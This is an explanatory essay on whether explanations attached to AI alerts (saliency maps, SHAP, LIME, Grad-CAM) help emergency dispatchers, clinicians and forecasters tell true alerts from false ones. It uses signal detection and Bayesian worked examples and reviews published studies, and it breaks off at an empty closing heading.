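# Explanations of AI alerts and the trust of emergency responders and decision-makers

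## Alerts, explanations and the difference between warranted and inflated trust

In emergency work, an AI alert is a warning from an automated system to a person who must decide whether to act on it. Software processes data such as call audio, a camera feed, river gauge readings or a patient's vital signs, and displays a message when its score passes a set threshold. Many alerts include an explanation of what triggered them, such as a list of contributing factors, highlighted words or a heat map over an image. People often hope that explanations will increase trust in the system, but whether users should trust it more on a particular alert is a separate question.

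Suppose a man tells an emergency dispatcher that his father has collapsed in the kitchen and is "sort of snoring". Forty seconds into the call, an alert on the dispatcher's screen reads "possible cardiac arrest, 81%" and lists the words that affected the score most, "collapsed" and "snoring". The dispatcher can tell the son to start chest compressions and send the nearest advanced crew, or continue with the scripted questions. Dismissing a correct alert would delay compressions, while acting on a false one would send the crew to a man who has only fainted, and they may not be free for the next call. The dispatcher can't tell from the highlighted words whether the alert is right, because gasping that sounds like snoring is common in the first minutes of a cardiac arrest, but the son may be hearing ordinary snoring.

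Systems of this kind are already in use. Copenhagen's emergency medical service has tested a cardiac arrest alert in a randomized trial. In the United States, CISA (2025), the federal cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, lists wildfire sensors that feed 911 alerting systems and can send thermal images with the warning, as well as audio gunshot detectors. It also lists a system in Hamilton County, Tennessee, that detects certain keywords in calls and alerts supervisors so they can monitor the call live. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live 911 medical calls since 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026).

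It is harder to say how common the alerts are. In a December 2026 survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, 42% of 911 centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to Carey (2026), in *Survey*. That figure counts centers that are still comparing vendors as well as those that run AI on every call, and it covers all kinds of AI, much of which transcribes or translates and raises no alert. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* describes an earlier survey of how centers that had already adopted AI used it. One in four named real-time transcription and 19% named translation, while 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. Fairfax County, Virginia, is also adding transcription and translation, according to NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency. The share of centers where an AI alert can interrupt a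 dispatcher is probably well below 42%.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behavior of acting on the system's output. Trust and reliance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, point out that people may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust it highly just because it tends to agree with them.

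People over-rely on alerts when they act on a wrong one and under-rely on them when they dismiss a correct one. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency of people to follow an automated cue instead of looking for evidence themselves. It isn't the only cause, since a dispatcher can question a caller carefully and still reach the wrong answer.

How much trust an alert deserves depends first on its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be true. For rare emergencies this share is often low even when the system is good. Suppose 1 call in 100 is a cardiac arrest, and the software flags 90% of the arrests and 5% of all other calls. Out of 10,000 calls it flags 90 arrests and 495 other calls, so about 15% of its alerts are true. Acting on every alert would mean being wrong most of the time, but a dispatcher who ignored them all would miss 90 correct warnings.

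Calibration is how closely the confidence of a person or system matches how often they are right. If well-calibrated software shows "81%" on each of a hundred alerts, about 81 of them should be true. Dispatchers also need discrimination, the ability to tell true alerts from false ones. A dispatcher who knows that 15% of alerts are true, and gives each one a 15% chance of being true, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones to act on.

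A rise in trust scores on a questionnaire cannot show whether the trust is deserved. Questionnaires typically ask about the system as a whole, after the fact. A user who has learned to spot the good alerts may rate it higher, and so may a user who has stopped checking. The answers also predict behavior only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's stated reliance on the AI correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Participants who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. A higher trust score could therefore be a bad sign for a service that wants its dispatchers to look at the evidence.

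### The test, and a case of 100 alerts

Distinguishing warranted from inflated trust requires data on how people behave when an alert is right and when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect. Taken literally, nobody could reliably meet this standard, because people responding to an alert don't know whether it is correct. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) objects that such definitions lack a formal statistical grounding. It separates how often a person follows the AI from how well they distinguish cases where it is right from cases where it is wrong, and measures the losses from each against what a rational decision-maker could achieve on the same task.

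Researchers can test whether an explanation produces warranted or inflated trust by measuring how often people accept correct and incorrect alerts, with and without the explanation on the screen. If the explanation raises acceptance of correct alerts without raising acceptance of incorrect ones, it has helped people tell them apart, and any added trust is warranted. If acceptance of both rises and people distinguish them no better than before, the added trust is inflated.

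In a hypothetical example, a system raises 100 alerts, of which 18 are true and 82 are false. Without explanations, the operator acts on 15 of the true alerts and 30 of the false ones. The operator acts on 17 true and 55 false alerts with explanation A, and on 17 true and 20 false alerts with explanation B.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts acted on, of 18 | 15 (83%) | 17 (94%) | 17 (94%) |
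| False alerts acted on, of 82 | 30 (37%) | 55 (67%) | 20 (24%) |
| All alerts acted on | 45 | 72 | 37 |
| Share of those that were true | 33% | 24% | 46% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.31 | 1.15 | 2.29 |
| Criterion, c | −0.31 | −1.02 | −0.45 |

A and B are equally good on hits, but a comparison of how often the operator went along with the system would favor A by a wide margin, 72 alerts to 37, and would rank B below no explanation.

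The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a standard way of describing how people or instruments pick a signal out of noise. The theory supposes that each alert leaves the operator with some amount of evidence, that true alerts leave more of it on average than false ones, and that the operator acts whenever the evidence passes a personal threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the theory to people working with alerting systems and defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the averages for signal and for noise, counted in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the operator cannot tell true from false. With H for the share of true alerts acted on and F for the share of false ones,

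$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Without explanations, H = 15/18 gives 0.97 and F = 30/82 gives −0.34, and the difference, d′, is 1.31. With A, the positions are 1.59 and 0.44, and d′ falls to 1.15. With B, they are 1.59 and −0.69, and d′ rises to 2.29. The criterion c describes the operator's threshold for acting, and the further it falls below zero, the more readily the operator acts. A's effect was almost entirely on this threshold, because it made the operator much more willing to believe alerts but only slightly worse at telling true alerts from false ones.

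*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the field's usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not reveal shifts like this one in how much evidence people demand.

Someone might still defend A. A missed cardiac arrest is far worse than a wasted trip, and A's operator caught two more. The defense has something to it, because the right threshold does depend on the costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard rule; applied to these alerts, and counting only the costs of errors, it tells the operator to act when the evidence is at least β* times as likely under a true alert as under a false one, where

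$$\beta^* = \frac{82}{18} \times \frac{\text{cost of a needless dispatch}}{\text{cost of a missed emergency}}.$$

If a miss is as bad as about 4.6 needless dispatches, β* equals 1. If it is as bad as fifty, β* drops below 0.1 and the operator should act on quite weak evidence. So explanation A could move an overcautious operator toward a better threshold, but so could an instruction to act more readily. An operator whose d′ stayed at 1.31, and who lowered the threshold until 17 true alerts got through, would also act on about 50 false ones. With explanation A, the number is 55. Any benefit from A therefore comes from making the operator readier to act, and an instruction would do this slightly better.

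The example also shows how unreliable these figures are when true emergencies are few. If A's operator had caught 16 true alerts instead of 17, d′ would have been about 0.8, and if the operator had caught all 18, it would have been infinite. A common correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes, adds one half to each count of hits or false alarms and one to each total. The three values then become 1.24, 0.98 and 2.10. The order stays the same, but 18 true alerts are too few to conclude much from a gap like the one between no explanation and A, so real studies need many people, many alerts, or both.

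Splitting trials by whether the AI's advice was correct can overturn a result that looks favorable. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce, and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

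### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Many experiments report a different pair of measures, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. The participant first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, then decides again. The first decision is needed because agreement alone is weak evidence of reliance. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), reliance can't be inferred when the first decision already matches the advice, since the person may simply have held the same view. The measures therefore use only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ.

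Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of a person's own mistakes that they correct when the AI is right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, AI right, switched to the AI}}{\text{all cases wrong at first with the AI right}}.$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct first answers that they keep when the AI is wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right at first, AI wrong, kept own answer}}{\text{all cases right at first with the AI wrong}}.$$

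Both run from 0 to 1, and someone who changed their judgment exactly when they should would score 1 on each. In the example of 100 alerts, we can assume that the operator had recognized 10 of the 18 real emergencies and wrongly suspected 10 of the other 82 cases before seeing any alert, and kept those views afterward. That leaves 8 missed emergencies that the operator could correct by following the alerts, and 72 correct judgments that following them would make wrong. Without explanations, RAIR is 5/8, or 0.63, and RSR is 52/72, or 0.72. Both explanations raise RAIR to 0.88, but A lowers RSR to 0.38 while B raises it to 0.86, so a study that reported only RAIR would show no difference between them.

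Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, found in an experiment that the two measures moved in opposite directions. They asked 57 people with some experience of AI, none recruited as emergency responders, to audit 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones, of which 14 were right and 6 wrong. One group saw no explanations, one had a dashboard of them, and one could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations. RAIR was 0.35 without explanations, 0.50 with the dashboard and 0.48 with the chatbot. RSR was 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chatbot.

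That looks like explanation A, but accuracy also rose with both tools. Participants judged 62% of the alerts correctly without explanations, 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chatbot. If each decision was a plain accept or reject, the reported averages imply that people without explanations accepted about 76% of right alerts and 70% of wrong ones. Those shares were about 93% and 70% with the dashboard, and 93% and 80% with the chatbot. By this estimate, both tools helped people tell right alerts from wrong ones, though the chatbot also led them to accept more wrong alerts. The fall in RSR is a reason to worry about the chatbot, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only six alerts were wrong and the measure counts only those that a participant had at first judged correctly.

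A working service can also rarely compute RAIR or RSR, because both need a decision made before the advice, and a dispatcher on a live call does not write one down before the alert arrives. Experiments can ask for it. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for decisions in more than one step, usually with a first decision before the advice. A service can compute hits and false alarms if it also finds out what happened to patients whose alerts staff dismissed.

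Results from such experiments also need care when applied to an emergency service. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These figures are in effect an RAIR of 0.34 and an RSR of 0.80. Treating them as a hit rate of 0.34 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 gives a d′ of only about 0.4, so people discriminated poorly, and mostly they stuck to their first answer. But the AI in those datasets was right 77% of the time, so making people more willing to accept its advice, even indiscriminately, would tend to raise their accuracy. In the invented case, only 18% of the alerts were true, and making people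 more willing to accept them cut the share of correct decisions from 67% to 44%.

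## How saliency maps and feature attributions work, and how well they describe the model

An explanation can help someone tell true alerts from false ones only if it differs noticeably between the two. Most explanations that come with alerts are feature attributions, which score each input by how much it moved the model's output. A saliency map shows these scores as a heat map over an image. SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM are among the most common methods. Engineers usually judge them by their faithfulness, meaning how accurately they describe what the model computed. A false alert can have a perfectly faithful explanation, because faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the model's output was correct.

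### SHAP and a deterioration alert

SHAP produces the bar charts that accompany many medical and weather predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a result from game theory about how to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's score for a given case and its average score.

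Suppose a hospital's software estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate in the next few hours. The estimate is 10% with no information about the patient, 30% with only a fast breathing rate, and 20% with only a high level of lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply. With both, the estimate is 60% and the software sends an alert.

The share of the 50-point rise that belongs to each input depends on which one enters the calculation first. If the breathing rate enters first, it adds 20 points and lactate then adds 30. If lactate enters first, it adds 10 points and the breathing rate then adds 40. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the breathing rate gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points and lactate gets (30 + 10)/2 = 20. The two bars sum to 50. For any number of inputs, the score of input *i* is

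$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where F is the set of all inputs, S is a group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. With two inputs, both fractions are one half.

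Even in this small case, the bars don't show the interaction between the two signs. Separately, the signs would have added only 30 points in total, and the other 20 come from the signs occurring together. SHAP splits those 20 points equally between the two inputs, so a nurse who reads "lactate +20" may not realize that high lactate alone would have added 10.

If the breathing sensor slips and reports 32 breaths a minute for a patient who is taking 16, the software receives the same two inputs as before and gives the same 60% risk. SHAP also draws the same bars of 30 and 20 points. With the true breathing rate, the software would have given 20%. The bars describe the calculation correctly, but they would look the same for a patient who really was deteriorating, so they don't show that the reading is wrong. They do show the nurse which reading contributed most, and the nurse could check it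 by counting breaths.

Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only method of its kind with three properties. The scores sum to the model's output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes to make that input matter more. The proof doesn't establish a single correct explanation, because someone still has to decide what v(S) means. Most models can't run if an input such as lactate is missing, so the method has to fill in a value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes a "conditional" approach, which averages over patients who share the known values, from an "interventional" one, which draws the missing value from patients in general, as if it were unrelated to the known values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, then assume the inputs are independent to make the calculation manageable.

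The choice matters whenever inputs are correlated, as vital signs usually are. Suppose a simpler model uses only the breathing rate, giving a score of 50% if it is fast and 10% if it isn't. On this ward, half the patients have both fast breathing and high lactate, and the other half have neither, so the average score is 30%. For a patient with both signs, the interventional version gives the breathing rate 20 points and lactate none. The conditional version gives them 10 each, because patients with high lactate on this ward always have fast breathing. Both sets of bars add up to the 20-point difference between the patient's score and the average. But the conditional version credits lactate, which the model doesn't use, and the interventional version relies on scores for patients with fast breathing and normal lactate, who don't exist on this ward.

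### LIME and Grad-CAM

LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a much simpler model around it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model without access to its internals. For the call about the collapsed father, it would work like this:

1. Make many copies of the transcript, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the cardiac arrest model on every copy and record its score.
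3. Give more weight to copies that differ less from the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from which words are present, with a cap on how many words it may use.
5. Show the words with the largest coefficients.

In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimizes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z) - g(z')\big]^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where f is the model under explanation, x is the original transcript, z is an altered copy, z′ lists the words left in it, D is the distance between the copy and the original, and Ω penalizes complicated explanations. The user has to choose σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, as well as the number of copies and the cap on words. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's own settings were rules of thumb, which can break the guarantee that the scores add up. They derived weights that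 make the same procedure return SHAP values, a variant called KernelSHAP. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if the model behaves in a very nonlinear way even close to the case in question, no faithful linear explanation may exist. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and telling the user, which seems a sensible thing to put next to an alert.

Grad-CAM works on image networks and needs access to their internals. In a convolutional network, the last convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the score for one class, such as "smoke". They calculate how much that score would change if each cell of each grid increased slightly, which is the gradient, and average the result over each grid to get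 one weight per grid. They then add the grids together using those weights and set any negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Here y is the class score, Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, Z is the number of cells in it, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. L becomes the heat map when it is stretched over the photograph. The map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in the paper's networks, so each cell covers about half a percent of the photograph and could contain a distant column of smoke.

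The original evaluation of Grad-CAM used everyday photographs, and the task was to name the main object and draw a box around it. The error rate was 56.5% with boxes derived from Grad-CAM and 61.1% with an older method based on raw gradients. Both rates include photographs where the network named the object wrongly, which happened in 30.4% of all photographs. Among the photographs it named correctly, the Grad-CAM box was wrong in roughly 38%. This was a good result in 2016 for a network trained without boxes, but many of the heat maps could still have missed the object.

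### Maps that survive the destruction of the model

Researchers can test these methods by damaging the model and checking whether the explanation changes, comparing a saliency map with an expert's outline of a disease, or running two methods on the same prediction. These tests provide evidence about how faithfully an explanation describes the model. They can't show how explanations affect people's decisions, because nobody in them has to decide whether to believe or act on an alert.

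Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of the first kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a trained image network and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output, until none of its training remained. At each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original. A map that describes what the network learned should change as the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same through all 17 stages.

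In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training data, so that a network could learn them only by memorizing. Networks trained this way got over 95% of the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some of the saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no model and no training.

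This happens partly because several methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the image's outline appears in the map regardless of the gradient. A saliency map of a wildfire camera image that traces a ridge and a plume could therefore look convincing even if it came from a network with random weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of these checks depend on the task. On pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The objection is sound for Guided Backpropagation, because in a photograph of a single bird, a map that outlines the bird may be correct and still look the same after the model's weights are randomized. This makes the test a less certain guide to which methods are bad, but it doesn't show that a convincing map is faithful.

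Recent work has applied the test to transformers, a newer kind of network, with mixed results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its own design changed a great deal when the weights were randomized. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026) found a partial failure in LeGrad, a method made for transformers. Randomizing only the last block of the network changed the predicted disease in a third to two thirds of the images, but the maps still had a correlation above 0.93 with the originals. The maps did break down when the randomization went deeper. Maps that combined gradients with activations, as Grad-CAM does, passed the test, though the paper calls passing "a weak guarantee" because it doesn't show that a map falls on a lesion.

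In a deletion test, which is more demanding, researchers remove the highlighted pixels and measure how far the model's output falls. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, also from 2026, reports this and three other checks on scans from 47 patients. A larger share of the map tended to fall inside the lesion when the model had outlined the lesion more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.405. The sample is small, but this suggests that a scattered map may accompany a poor result, which could help users tell good results from poor ones. The paper treats the checks as evidence of internal consistency, not of clinical meaning.

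### Irrelevant cues and the location of disease

Attributions can reveal when a model is right for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues gave an early example with a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who saw that the classifier relied on these words would know not to expect 94% accuracy on other text.

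In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find five conditions in 93,203 chest X-rays, with the lungs blacked out for some of the networks. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. With a box around the lungs removed, the AUC for pneumonia was still 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. Networks trained on complete images did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. A radiology resident who looked at a sample with the lungs removed found 2 of the 35 conditions present.

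SHAP revealed some of what the networks were using. It highlighted pacemakers in images that a network labeled as showing an enlarged heart, which makes sense because people with heart disease are more likely to have a pacemaker. In other images it highlighted patches near the edge where nobody could see anything of interest. Sourget and colleagues point out that SHAP may miss cues spread over the whole image, such as noise from a particular scanner.

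The failure in their eye scans is subtler, because SHAP highlighted the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma, and so the map seemed reassuring. But doctors look at the disc's proportions, and its overall size is not a sign of the disease. When the team slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in one group of images and not the other, the AUC of a network trained on discs alone rose from 0.78 to 1.0. The network could evidently use size as a cue, and a heat map can't show whether it used the disc's size or its proportions. Attributions therefore seem to expose a bad cue when it is a separate, visible thing that a person can name, and to do much worse when it is diffuse or lies where doctors would look anyway.

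This also complicates tests that compare maps with the location of disease. If a network uses the edge of the picture, a faithful map should highlight the edge and will score badly, so a poor score can result from a problem with either the map or the model.

On chest X-rays, the evidence is fairly favorable but thin. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images*, from 2021, compared Grad-CAM maps with boxes drawn by a radiologist and found good agreement overall, though two of its three networks located nodules relatively poorly. In 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, all from images it had classified correctly. They judged that 95% of the maps matched the expected area at least partly and that 9% highlighted visible artifacts. On lung CT scans, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves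 lung cancer detection from CT images*, also from 2026, made a more exacting comparison, using 912 images with lesions outlined by radiologists. The overlap between map and outline, as a share of the area covered by either, averaged 0.72, and the hottest point fell inside the lesion 91% of the time. The few lesions it missed were mostly very faint or under 3 mm across.

Someone who has to catch a model's incorrect predictions needs to see saliency maps for those predictions, not just for correct ones. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a 2024 study of tuberculosis screening, includes maps for five X-rays that its model correctly called abnormal and five that it wrongly called abnormal. The maps highlighted regions in the false alarms too, and two different mapping methods mostly agreed on those regions.

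Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, asked 36 radiologists to describe what they saw in the highlighted areas of 20 lung scans. The radiologists agreed on the basic label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", in only 5 of 41 areas. In the three harmless cases that the AI had called cancer, most of them labeled the highlighted spot a nodule, and they used words associated with cancer more often than for the harmless cases the AI got right. Three cases are too few to settle much, but the highlighted spots seem to have looked suspicious to the radiologists too, so it isn't obvious how a map that shows where to look could have helped them reject those alarms.

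### When two methods explain one prediction differently

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen two methods explain the same prediction differently. The team then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. One dataset described criminal defendants using seven inputs each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for a number of defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions.

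The strongest and weakest agreement between methods both occurred on images. The rank correlation was about 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches of a picture, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to practitioners who build or study models and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the answers either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favorite method, or showed that the person didn't know. A dispatcher would have less basis for choosing and usually wouldn't learn of the conflict, since an alert normally shows only the output of the method the vendor chose.

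How much this disagreement matters depends on why the methods differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many reported disagreements aren't real, because the methods compute different quantities. The ward where lactate got either 0 or 10 points is an example. The paper recommends checking that both methods explain the same output with the same inputs, fill in missing values the same way, and have run long enough to be accurate, before concluding that they conflict. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. I don't think either point solves the problem for the bar chart on an alert screen, because someone forty seconds into an emergency call can't work out what each method computed, as a developer with a free afternoon could.

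The explanation can also change when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions and found that the attributions depended on the type of model. A hospital that replaced its software with an equally accurate product could see different reasons for the same alerts. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure an explanation's faithfulness to the model. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that they have proposed so many measures that a user still doesn't know which explanation method to pick.

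### Wildfire forecasts and emergency triage

SHAP is popular in hazard forecasting, but *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists faithfulness and stability among the method's unsolved technical problems. Vu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to explain wildfire predictions in *From Black Box to Insight*. They trained five kinds of model on two datasets. The larger dataset has 25,722 samples from the Mediterranean, each with 30 days of data on 24 inputs such as temperature, humidity and soil moisture. Accuracy on this dataset ranged from 75.0% to 87.5%. SHAP attributed the predictions mostly to temperature and humidity in the last few days before a fire, as fire scientists would expect.

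Retraining the model on subsets of its inputs gave a partial check on the SHAP rankings. A model retrained on the ten highest-ranked inputs reached 83.9%, and one retrained on the ten lowest-ranked reached 80.1%. So the ranking is somewhat informative, but the gap is small, probably because weather inputs overlap so much that the lower-ranked ones carry much of the same information.

On average, soil moisture pushed the prediction away from fire in one neural network, an LSTM, and toward it in another, a Transformer, although their accuracies were 87.0% and 87.5%. For the Transformer, LIME and SHAP gave similar results for soil moisture but different results for fixed inputs such as population and land cover. Daytime and nighttime land surface temperature were among the most influential inputs, but about a third of their values were missing, and the team had filled the gaps with averages.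 The bar for land surface temperature doesn't show whether a satellite measured the value or the team filled it in, just as the bar for breathing rate didn't show that the sensor had slipped.

Vu and colleagues computed SHAP values only for fires that the model had predicted correctly, to keep the results consistent and reliable. The study therefore does not show how explanations for false alarms compare with those for correct predictions. An emergency manager would need that comparison, because forecasters do not know in advance which predictions are correct.

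The abstract says that the analysis supports decisions by "domain experts and response teams", but no forecaster, firefighter or planner used the explanations to decide anything in the study. Its experiments measured the accuracy of models, plotted attributions and compared SHAP with LIME. The explanations might well help users, but these experiments don't show that they do. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, a 2025 review, recommends measuring three things separately: faithfulness, stability from one run to the next, and whether clinicians make better decisions faster.

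*A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (Brown, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) applies SHAP to a model that predicts, when a patient reaches the emergency department, whether the hospital will admit them. The paper states that clinician trust motivated the work but was not tested directly. Before recalibration, the model systematically overestimated the chance of admission. SHAP scores add up to the model's output, so they would have accounted for the overestimate as fully as for the rest of the prediction. In a test on 183,789 visits, 63% of the patients the model flagged were admitted. The other 37%, roughly 27,000 people, went home, and SHAP could have produced a complete chart of reasons for each of those incorrect predictions.

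## Arguments on whether an explanation should change trust

If SHAP can produce a complete chart of reasons for a wrong prediction, then a chart is not evidence that the prediction is right. Operators mostly judge whether the reasons look convincing, so an explanation's value depends on how often convincing reasons accompany true alerts compared with false ones.

### An explanation as evidence

Suppose 17.8% of a system's alerts are true, about the same share as in the earlier example of 100 alerts. An operator who knows this figure and nothing else should give each alert a 17.8% chance of being true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then says how far a convincing explanation should raise that chance:

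$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{convincing})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{convincing})} = \frac{0.178}{0.822} \times \frac{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{false})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the explanation convinces the operator in 90% of true alerts and 80% of false ones, the ratio is only 1.125, and belief should rise from 17.8% to about 20%. If it convinces in 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, the ratio is 4.5 and belief should rise to about 49%. Out of 1,000 alerts, the numbers look like this:

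| | Convinces in 90% of true, 80% of false | Convinces in 90% of true, 20% of false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts with a convincing explanation, of 178 | 160 | 160 |
| False alerts with a convincing explanation, of 822 | 658 | 164 |
| Chance of a true alert if the explanation convinces | 20% | 49% |
| Chance of a true alert if it doesn't | 10% | 3% |

An operator who has the 90/80 explanation but reads it as the 90/20 one will be 49% confident in alerts with convincing explanations, though only 20% of them are true. The operator will also be too quick to dismiss alerts with unconvincing explanations, giving them a 3% chance of being true when the real figure is 10%.

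How much harm this does depends on how bad each kind of error is. For a smoke sensor in an empty warehouse, missing a fire is perhaps only twice as bad as a needless trip, so the operator should act when the chance of a fire is above one in three. Without explanations, the best policy is to ignore the alerts, which results in 178 missed fires, the equivalent of 356 needless trips. The 90/20 explanation reduces the harm to the equivalent of 200 needless trips, because the operator can act on the convincing alerts alone. The 90/80 explanation doesn't help an operator who reads it correctly, since even a convincing alert has only a 20% chance of being a real fire. An operator who misreads it will act on 818 alerts, and the resulting errors will be equivalent to 694 needless trips, nearly twice the harm of ignoring the system.

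For a cardiac arrest, if a miss is as bad as fifty needless dispatches, the dispatcher should act whenever the chance of an arrest is above about 2%. Every probability in the bottom two rows of the table is higher than that, so neither explanation should change the decision. Explanations are most useful when the decision is close, and least useful when a miss is so much worse than a needless dispatch that the dispatcher should act on every alert anyway.

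The rates of 90% and 80% depend on both the explanation and the person reading it. If training taught the operator to recognize half of the false alerts that used to be convincing, the rate for false alerts would fall to 40%, and a convincing explanation would raise belief to about 33%. A more persuasive design can make a convincing explanation weaker evidence. If a display convinced users in 99% of true alerts and 95% of false ones, a convincing explanation would raise belief only to 18.4%. A vendor who picks the design that users find most convincing may well end up with a display like this. To measure these rates, a service could show staff old alerts with the outcomes hidden, ask which explanations they find convincing, and compare the answers with what happened.

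The likelihood ratio must also account for what the operator already knows. If a dispatcher suspects a cardiac arrest because the caller mentioned snoring, and then sees "snoring" highlighted on the screen, treating the highlight as a second reason to believe the alert would count the same evidence twice.

### What an ideal reader would learn

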